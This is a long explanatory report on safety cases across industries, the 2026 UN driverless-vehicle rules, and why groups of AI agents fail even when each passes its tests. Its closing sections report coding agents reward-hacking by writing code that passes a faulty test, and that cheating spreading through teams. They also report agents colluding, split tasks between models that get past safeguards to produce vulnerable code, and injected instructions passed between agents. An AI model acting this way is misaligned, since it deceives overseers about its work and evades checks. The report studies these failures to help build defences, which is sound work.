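A new reactor design needs a safety case before construction. When Britain was considering an American design, a public inquiry that began in 1983 spent almost two years examining it, relying largely on the pre-construction safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes detailed principles for safety cases, which it expects to be intelligible, valid, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward-looking. The nuclear industry has the longest experience with safety cases, but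 ONR has still found common shortcomings on all eight counts.

The railways adopted safety cases in 1994, when the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail. Each train operator wrote a case, and the infrastructure controller, which ran the track, reviewed and approved it. A company that hosts AI agents from several suppliers has a similar job, since it must judge whether each new agent can run safely alongside the others. Sujan and colleagues count the controller's review among the strengths of the rail regime, because it may have made companies commit resources to working together. Critics could answer that nobody would have needed to enforce cooperation if the government had kept the railway whole.

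Healthcare adopted safety cases much later. At the time of the comparison, only one British healthcare regulator required them. It asked the makers and users of National Health Service software for a "clinical safety case" modelled on the military one. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body. It then asked pump makers for a similar document, but limited the request to this type of device because it had no experience with the method.

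Sujan and colleagues advise hospitals against using safety cases to prove that their care is acceptably safe, at least in the short term, because hospitals have no shared idea of how much risk is acceptable. They suggest that hospitals instead use the document to set out the risks they know about. Hospitals will do this honestly only if the regulator promises not to punish them for what they reveal.

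The comparison, based on expert reviews from early 2011, found that good practice in every industry was to treat the safety case as a living document. This is difficult when the document is long. One consultant estimated that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform is 390 to 610 pages long, and Sujan and colleagues doubt that petrochemical companies would keep up the effort without pressure from a regulator.

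The industries differ most in how clearly they define a good safety case for reviewers. Nuclear reviewers can judge a case against the principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Carmakers, whose driverless vehicles now need their own safety cases, had no clear criteria, and some of their cases were bulky files that did little more than comply with the letter of a standard.

### Aircraft software

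Regulators approve civil aircraft software mainly by a prescriptive route, checking it against a list of objectives. For example, the aircraft software standard DO-178B requires developers to establish the longest time their programs could take to run, because a correct command that arrives late can still endanger an aircraft. Developers don't have to argue that meeting the objectives makes the aircraft safe.

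In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby argues that the debates of the committees behind the standard amount to a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. These debates save every later applicant a great deal of work. But the committees generally don't write the argument down, so someone with an unusual new system can't look up why the standard includes an objective or check whether the reason still applies.

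Anyone who claims that a dangerous industry needs safety cases has to explain the safety record of airliners. Airliners have extremely low accident rates, and Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that certifying them has never required a safety case.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type built in the 1960s, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, having just refuelled in mid-air. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that within 90 seconds of refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist from another part of the aircraft. A camera operator soon reported flames from the rear of the engines on the right side. The pilots sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft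 exploded at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died.

Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew couldn't reach the fire, which was in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led a two-year review for the government and traced the danger back to design decisions from the 1960s onwards. The aircraft had repeatedly leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. The air force then flew the ageing fleet harder in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing the aircraft's retirement while the Ministry of Defence reorganised itself and cut budgets.

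The ministry had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished 18 months before the loss. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the ministry's project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers".

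*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The ministry's team accepted the case as complete during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel lay close to very hot pipes.

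On paper, the process had what a safety case needs, including an author who knew the design well, an independent adviser and an officer who signed. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so those writing the safety case started from the conclusion they were supposed to test. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, since much of it came from younger aircraft on a lighter schedule.

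Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". He found that military safety cases in general were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some of the consultants had never seen the aircraft they wrote about. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but did not assess the quality of the argument. Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard a similar complaint a few years earlier from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

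Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, under the name "Risk Cases". Each type of aircraft would have one short case, backed by one register of risks, and the crews and mechanics who worked with the aircraft would have a major role in writing the case. He said the cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that whoever writes a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and should point out where more work is needed.

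The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, but the name "Risk Case" didn't last, and the ministry's contractors still write safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the Risk Case, and the regulator or the armed services to write it. This seems doubtful, because a regulator that owns a case has a reason to defend it, which conflicts with his demand for thorough independence in regulation. The advice about front-line staff is easier to apply elsewhere. For the retailer with the two refund agents, it means that the manager who reads the escalations should help write the case.

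### The quarrel after Deepwater Horizon

People have used the Nimrod to argue both for and against safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. But Haddon-Cave, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a carefully prepared case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Both could be right, because safety cases might help people who are looking for danger and harm those who want reassurance. It therefore matters how often each happens, which a single accident can't show.

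In 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission then recommended that the United States adopt something similar to the North Sea regime (Hopkins, *Explaining "Safety Case"*). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had advised the commission and helped write its report, but she opposed the idea. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, the framing McDermid and Kelly had warned against. She summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers.

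Leveson's first concern is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons, and she thinks reviewers are prone to the same mistake. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

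Leveson also doubts that regulators can understand the arguments they receive. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to follow in detail, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

Britain also had far more inspectors for each oil and gas installation than the United States. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported one inspector for every three installations in Britain and one for every 56 in the United States. Leveson puts the British figure at about one inspector per installation. Even at the newspaper's lower ratio, the United States would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors for its 3,500 installations, and it had about 60. Leveson expected that a safety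 case regime without the extra staff would leave the industry without adequate oversight.

Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the offshore regime at HSE and was then advising the US Chemical Safety Board, reviewed Leveson's paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a problem. He says this is why Britain and Australia insist that a regulator rigorously challenge every case, and he complains that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. His answer works only where the regulator has enough capable people, so he and Leveson disagree less about staffing than they seem to.

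Leveson and Wilkinson differ more sharply over whether rules would work better than safety cases. Leveson points out that the industries with the best safety records, such as civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, do not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that the navy runs a few classes of similar submarines within one organisation, whereas oil companies run many kinds of installation, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He adds that Cullen wanted both fixed rules and safety cases, and that Britain has both.

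This is a good reply, and it also explains why civil aviation is an exception. A regulator can write a detailed list for systems that are alike and change slowly. Groups of AI agents are more like oil platforms, because operators combine different models under different rules.

Steinzor objects to the British regime on other grounds. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may read the whole case, so no outsider can check it. She also considers the limit on tolerable risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, far too high. A worker who spent 20 years at that limit would have about a 2 per cent chance of dying on the job.

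Her strongest evidence comes from HSE's own inspections of about 100 offshore installations in the mid-2000s. HSE rated the physical condition of more than half of them as poor. The ventilation systems meant to keep smoke and toxic gas away from the crew in an emergency failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. Managers were also relying on theoretical risk assessments to make up for worn-out equipment. By law, every installation in British waters needed an accepted safety case, so acceptance did not ensure that the equipment worked. Still, the regulator found the problems and published the results.

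### What the accident figures can show

Leveson claims in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, "such as offshore oil exploration and production", have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data don't support her claim. He is right that the claim needs a source, but he gives no figures, only a link to HSE statistics. He admits that these start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime began, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer when it was introduced.

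In *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, a discussion paper for the Chemical Safety Board, Hopkins (2013) compares the number of major North Sea disasters in the 1980s with the number over the next 25 years. There were two in the 1980s. The Alexander Kielland rig capsized in Norwegian waters in 1980, killing 123 people, and the Piper Alpha disaster followed in 1988. At that rate, about six more would have occurred over the next 25 years, but none did. Hopkins supports safety cases but warns that the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

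A calculation shows how small they are. If nothing had changed, and each disaster was equally likely to happen at any time in those 33 years, the chance that both would fall in the first eight is (8/33)², or about 6 per cent. Even this figure makes the regime look better than it should, because the eight years start with one disaster and end with the other. The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. If we include a platform that sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991 with nobody on board, the chance that at least two of the three would fall in the first eight years is about 15 per cent.

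Researchers have tried to get around this by counting more common events. The European Commission estimated that safety cases had halved the risk of major accidents in British waters, based on a halving of the rate of injuries and deaths. But a firm can prevent slips on deck and still neglect its gas pipes. Hopkins rejects the Commission's inference because companies have often had very low injury rates right up to a disaster.

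Injury figures also vary with how diligently people report them. Steinzor's figures from a drilling trade association for 2007 to 2009 work out at 2.7 injuries needing medical treatment per million hours worked in American waters and 2.1 in European waters. She considers the gap surprisingly small. But reported injuries were about twice as common in Norway as in the United States over the same years, even though Norway had lower rates of deaths, fires, collisions and losses of well control. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, said the death rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. These comparisons favour the countries with safety cases, but those countries also had far more inspectors per installation.

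Oil and gas leaks are probably the best measure of the risk of a major accident, since a leak started the Piper Alpha disaster and leaks happen often enough to track. In British waters, the number of larger leaks fell by at least half after 1992, so that risk probably fell too, although the improvement in leaks had stalled by about 2007.

It is much harder to say why. After Piper Alpha, the industry was badly frightened, and it also got a new regulator and a law requiring emergency valves on pipelines. Every installation had to have a safety case, so there was no comparison group. In HSE's 1995 evaluation, nine of the 21 companies questioned said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence.

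HSE also reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but this came from risk calculations in a limited number of the safety cases themselves. A company that needs its case accepted has an incentive to calculate a falling risk, so these figures are a poor test of whether the cases worked. HSE gave a clearer figure for the cost, estimating that companies would have spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995.

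The evidence from other industries is no better. A 2006 study for HSE of safety cases for hazardous sites on land found no direct evidence that they reduced the risk of major accidents. It added that none should be expected, because such accidents are so rare. On the railways, serious train accidents declined after 1994, but they were already declining before then.

Most people who work with safety cases think they help. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review, also for HSE, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, nobody had thought about the operations in such a structured way before. This is useful evidence about how safety cases might work, though managers who have spent a lot of money on a safety case may well overrate its value.

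### Testing the method itself

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of the safety-case method originated, but in *Safety Cases* (2021) they concede that they found almost no research on whether a company gains more safety from writing a safety case than from spending the same money on something else. The most thorough study they discuss, from 2017, collected seven claims that supporters make, such as that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods and clarify who is responsible for what. Its evidence came entirely from published literature and from interviews in which people reported on their own work.

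Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases change what people do, rather than whether they have any effect. They think some effect is obvious, since safety cases at least use up money that could have paid for other safety work. They propose setting out rival theories, including some unflattering ones, and then observing engineers at work to see which theory fits. For example, writing the argument might expose hazards early enough for engineers to change the design, or engineers might finish the design first and then write whatever argument will get it approved. A researcher could compare these two theories by counting the design changes that began with the safety case. Observation could also show that hardly anyone has heard of the safety case, as was true at RAF Kinloss.

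AI developers could also test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. The oil industry could never run such an experiment, because it would have to let real platforms fail, but a group of AI agents can fail in simulation thousands of times at little cost. A certifier could plant known faults in simulated deployments, give some reviewers a safety case and others a checklist, and count how many faults each group finds.

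## How do the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles use the safety case?

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The Forum is a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to write a safety case. They cover everything from cars that can ask a person to take over to cars that never need a driver. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing from the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, describes them as the first global framework for self-driving systems.

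UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties. No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where no authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks the forum's documents, lists twelve parties that voted for No. 26, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

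### The steps to approval

The new rules first require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines the company uses to find and control hazards. The company's safety policy has to cover its objectives, the risks of automated driving over the whole life of the vehicle, who is responsible for what, and how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety.

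An audit like this can easily turn into a check on paperwork. The forum's experts are writing guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises two changes to the guidance that they discussed in July 2026. One replaced "effective communication channels" with a reference to the existence of such channels. The other dropped the expectation that staff keep up their skills through structured training, and focused instead on whether the company has training plans. The stated aim of the first change was to streamline the text, and the guidance cannot weaken the regulation. But an auditor who follows the new wording could approve a training plan that nobody has used. Haddon-Cave criticised the auditors of military safety cases for a similar habit.

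Next, the manufacturer describes the "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which the system is designed to drive. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, by day or night but not in snow. If it starts to snow, the car has to deal with conditions that its maker's safety claim doesn't cover. Under guidance proposed by the engineering association SAE and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it must then aim to stop in a safe place while obeying the traffic rules. The rules call the result a "mitigated risk condition". Some risk can remain, because Canada's examples of where a car might stop include the traffic lane itself, as well as a parking space and the shoulder.

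The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulation can cover thousands of rare situations cheaply, but its results are only as reliable as the software's imitation of the world. Track tests use real brakes and real rain, but engineers stage every event. Driving on public roads exposes the car to events nobody thought to stage, but dangerous ones are too rare to measure how well the car handles them.

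A late amendment to No. 26, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. In safety-case terms, simulated driving substitutes for real driving, and the amendment requires the manufacturer to state where that substitution stops being valid. The retailer would have to state the same kind of limit for its replay of old complaints.

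### What the safety case has to show

The top claim is that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support this claim with a safety management system and a documented case of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Covington.

Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the robotaxi avoids hitting pedestrians who step out from between parked cars at night. The evidence might be 20,000 simulated encounters and 200 runs on a track with a moving dummy. The safety case must then include an argument that the simulated encounters are a fair sample of real ones and that the simulated cameras perform as poorly in the dark as real cameras do. If the car brakes later on the track than in the simulation, the reviewer needs to find every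 other claim that relies on the same simulated cameras, which requires links between claims and evidence as well as the test results themselves.

Under the late amendment, the manufacturer must also describe in the safety case how each driving feature responds to a fault, for example by switching to a backup, relying on a different kind of sensor, or withdrawing the automated function. The guidance gives examples of how to interpret the requirements, but the drafters proposed to state that these examples are not compulsory. According to the proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each case must suit the particular system and its operating domain, and assessors should judge it on its own merits.

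Regulation No. 185 also has some gaps in tracing requirements to assessments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a September 2026 UK paper, the UK compared the sections that set requirements with the section that tells authorities how to assess them. Some requirements had no specific provision for assessment, and some assessments matched no requirement. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section, simplify it, merge it into the others or remove it. Until the drafters settle this, authorities in two countries could check the same requirement differently and disagree about whether a manufacturer meets it.

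Safety arguments are hardest to write for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan has asked the drafters to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. It sees advantages in them, including less dependence on detailed maps, but lists three difficulties: people can see little of how the model decides, engineers may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. In an older design, a reviewer could examine separate claims about detecting a pedestrian and about braking for one. There is no obvious way to divide the argument for an end-to-end model, so its safety case has to rely more on tests of the whole car.

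### The authority's tests and the years afterwards

The assessor reads the case and also runs confirmatory tests. According to a proposed explanation of the draft regulation on GlobalAutoRegs, the choice of test depends on the driving feature, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also draw on the safety claims. The tests can be run inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it, and the assessor may use simulation if the tools are suitable. Tests at the boundary seem especially useful because they show whether a robotaxi promptly detects that it is leaving its operating domain, for example when snow starts to fall, or keeps driving as before.

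A hazard the manufacturer overlooked may have no claim in the safety case, so assessors who take their tests only from the safety case would not test for it. They can guard against this by also drawing tests from the system description and by testing the car outside the conditions the manufacturer chose.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report certain events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. The experts proposed to define this failure partly by reference to the safety case, so that the manufacturer would have to report it if a car did not reach a safe state in the way the case describes. This is a good use of the safety case because it gives people a reason to consult it after the car has gone on sale.

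SAE identified a gap in this reporting duty, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The text does not require a report when a car stops successfully but in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic while coming to a stop. A robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station might therefore go unreported under this heading. The experts deferred the question of what to do when the stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

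Crash reports also come too late to help the people involved, so the European Commission has studied earlier warning signs. It tested several on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front would identify the crash about 88 per cent of the time, and the time left before a collision at current speeds would do so about 83 per cent of the time. However, the records come from human drivers. An automated car might keep a safe distance and still crash because it mistook a lorry for the sky, and neither measure would then give much warning.

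### One safety case, two legal routes

Under Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer applies to a type-approval authority, a government body that approves a vehicle design before the vehicles go on sale. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval. Switzerland asked whether authorities in those countries have the same powers over the safety case as the granting authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UK replied that the paragraph in question applied only to the granting authority.

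Mutual recognition saves the manufacturer from defending its safety case many times. It also lets a car enter a country based on a judgement made entirely elsewhere. This matters more when approval rests on an argument than when it rests on a list of measurements. Manufacturers may also learn which authorities ask the fewest questions.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the national standards, and the regulator can investigate later and force a recall. ISO would not call this certification. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 fits both kinds of country because it leaves open who assesses the safety case. Covington's briefing refers to "a designated assessor", whose identity depends on the jurisdiction. The drafters deleted a mention of the approval authority from at least one paragraph for the same reason.

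The same safety case can therefore support an application in Germany and a manufacturer's own declaration in the United States, but it won't necessarily get the same scrutiny. A country where manufacturers self-certify has to find someone other than an approval authority to challenge the case before the cars are on the road, or accept that it will be challenged afterwards.

### When the rules take effect

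Neither text is binding on manufacturers everywhere yet. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the members of the 1958 agreement about Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the members object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. A UN official told AFP that a few manufacturers "are already in the starting blocks", according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, but no one can hold an approval under the regulation before it takes effect. The forum will not vote on the guidance document until March 2027 at the earliest, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

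Adding No. 26 to the 1998 agreement's registry didn't change the law in any country. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA explains that each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027. Canada must write its own rules first. In *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, Vorano (2026) expects this to happen within the next few years.

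China has gone further than most countries. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft of No. 26, with additional and more detailed provisions to suit the Chinese system.

### Why there are so few pass marks

Amendments from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in two entries on falling back to a safe stop, and require image recordings to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. But the rules give no numerical definition of "as safe as a competent and careful human driver". The proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs calls for manufacturers to explain how they interpret the phrase, and does not presume that any one approach is better than the others.

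This gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. Suppose a robotaxi has eight injury crashes per 100 million kilometres. It would pass if its maker compared it with all drivers on the same roads, who have ten. Excluding drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones might lower the human figure to six, and the robotaxi would then fail. The second comparison is surely closer to "competent and careful". The guidance asks manufacturers to select and interpret their data on drivers appropriately, but an authority would have to notice an unsuitable comparison and be willing to argue about it.

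The drafters deliberately made the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described this balance to the forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Carmakers' and suppliers' associations praised the approach for keeping safety high while leaving room for innovation. The group's instructions for its next phase also require any new rules to be neutral between technologies, whereas a test designed around one arrangement of cameras and maps might fail a safer car that works differently.

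The drafters also have a statistical argument. If careful drivers caused one death per 200 million kilometres, a fleet of robotaxis would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death before its manufacturer could be 95 per cent confident that the fleet's death rate was no higher. No manufacturer can do that before approval, and a major software change could make the earlier driving irrelevant.

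The drafters were probably right not to put one number at the top, but they should not have left the comparison open until the results are in. An authority could ask each manufacturer to name its reference drivers and its limit before testing starts, as Chen does with failure budgets, and still let manufacturers argue for different limits. The drafters have listed both the safety-case requirements and early-warning measures for the next phase, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and should produce proposals by January 2029. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

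### What a group of agents can borrow

The concept of an operating domain applies almost unchanged to the refund agents, since the limits in the retailer's top claim already define one. The vehicle rules add a duty to respond sensibly at the domain's edge. If a customer writes about a stolen credit card, the agents should recognise that this is outside their domain, stop any payment and pass the complaint to the manager. The retailer should test this with complaints just beyond the boundary, as an assessor would test the robotaxi in light snow.

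That plan depends on the manager, much as driverless vehicles depend on remote staff. The UK has suggested that the drafters may need to add requirements for what a car does when it expects remote help and none arrives. A refund business needs a similar rule for when the manager is on holiday.

Bennett Jones reports that the vehicle rules also bar a driving system from relying on real-time learning that modifies the system itself, so a car can't change how it drives on its own after approval. A certificate for AI agents can likewise name exact model versions and forbid agents from changing their own instructions. The retailer will find this harder than a carmaker does, because its supplier may replace a model without asking. Reporting duties are easier to apply to AI agents, which can log every message and payment. The retailer could report each case in which the agents departed from the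 behaviour described in its safety case.

A vehicle, however, has one manufacturer responsible for all of it. Dividing that responsibility even modestly causes trouble. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have considered letting the supplier of a driving system get approval separately from the carmaker that installs it. This would avoid repeated assessments of the same system, but they warned that the requirements are difficult to split, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The retailer, by contrast, may have one supplier for the support agent, another for the revenue agent, and a rule between them that it wrote itself. Unless someone requires the retailer to make a safety case for the whole arrangement, each supplier can produce a good one for its own part without anyone producing one for the refunds.

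Driving is also a bounded task with a familiar standard. People disagree about how to measure whether a driver is competent and careful, but they know roughly what such a driver does. No similar standard exists for three coding agents deciding how much compute to give up for a shared job. Traffic law already determines who gives way when automated cars from different makers meet, but the coding agents' operator has to write the rules for sharing compute. An agent that behaved well under one version of those rules may hold back its compute under another.

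## Why can a group of agents fail when each agent has passed its tests?

A test of a single agent shows how it behaves in conditions the testers chose. In a group, an agent's conditions include the other agents, which react to what it does. So what is true of each agent alone may not be true of the group, even if every test result was correct.

Suppose two booksellers let software set the price of the same rare textbook. The first bot charges 2 per cent less than its competitor, to win the sale. The second charges 30 per cent more, because its owner has better reviews. Against a competitor whose price stays at £50, the first bot charges £49 and the second £65, so both pass their tests. When they face each other, every round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.30, or about 1.27, and after 41 rounds the book costs more than £1 million. Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011.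 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simple pricing bots reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

The first agent's behaviour is a function of the situation and of the second agent's behaviour, a = f(s, b), and the second agent's is b = g(s, a). Testing the first agent alone measures f only for the values of b that the testers thought of. The group can settle only where both equations hold, and the testers may not have tried that point. For the two bots, the equations are a = 0.98b and b = 1.30a, which both hold only when the prices are zero, so the bots cannot settle at any other price.

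Some claims about a single agent carry over to the group because they hold whatever the other agents do. If the retailer's payment software rejects any refund above £200, no message from the revenue agent can change that. But the claim has to be about the right quantity. A cap on each refund doesn't cap the total a customer receives, so if the retailer adds a second support agent with the same cap, a customer might collect £200 from each.

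Averages over individual agents can mislead too. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with 24 groups of nine agents, in which a group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested resource A and at least two requested B. Each agent saw a random number. When all nine members of a group saw the same number, 160 of the 216 agents requested A. When the experimenters spread the same numbers across the groups, 158 requested A, but the requests within each group were more mixed, which allowed nine groups to complete all eight jobs. A tester who recorded only how often agents requested A would have seen hardly any difference.

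Inability arguments can also fail when agents work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can jointly do something forbidden that neither can do alone. For example, if one agent can read customers' bank details and another can send emails outside the company, together they can leak the details. Spera, who works for an AI vendor and has a provisional patent on the checking method, acknowledges that the basic observation is old. The practical lesson is to check the agents' combined permissions as well as each agent's own. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, single models succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time. When someone divided the work between a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without them, the two models succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

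### A checklist for the hazard log

A team can't test for group failures it hasn't thought of. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups fail, depending on the agents' objectives and whether the operator wants the agents to cooperate. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table turns each item into a question the retailer could put in its hazard log.

| Item | How it arises | Question for the retailer |
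|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it | Do both agents mean the same thing by "resolved"? |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that would help some and hurt none | Can they block each other until the customer gives up? |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when the operator needs them to compete or check each other | Could the revenue agent start approving everything? |
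| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs | Does the revenue agent see the photos of the damaged shoes? |
| Network effects | Errors spread, or similar agents fail together | Do both agents run on the same model? |
| Selection pressures | Training or purchasing rewards bad traits | Does the shop keep whichever version pays out least? |
| Destabilising dynamics | Reactions feed on one another | Can offers and counter-offers escalate? |
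| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or can't withdraw mistaken ones | Who honours a promise that the other agent blocks? |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | What could the agents do with their combined permissions? |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents | Can a customer's message to one agent carry instructions to the other? |

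Hammond and colleagues ran two experiments that show why such questions need their own tests. In one, they trained one model to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Although each model had learned a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

In the other experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly 6 per cent per rewrite, which a tester who checked only one rewrite might well accept.

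For every row of the table, a safety case should contain either a claim with evidence or a reason the hazard can't arise. Hammond and colleagues say their categories overlap and may be incomplete. When they wrote, they knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents.

The retailer should also consult the failure modes that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list for agents under a single operator in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. One is "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The researchers recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and moving gradually to settings where a failure could do more harm.

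### Cheating that spreads

Coding agents sometimes cheat by writing code that produces the answer a test expects without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how this behavior spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

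When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the team's earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

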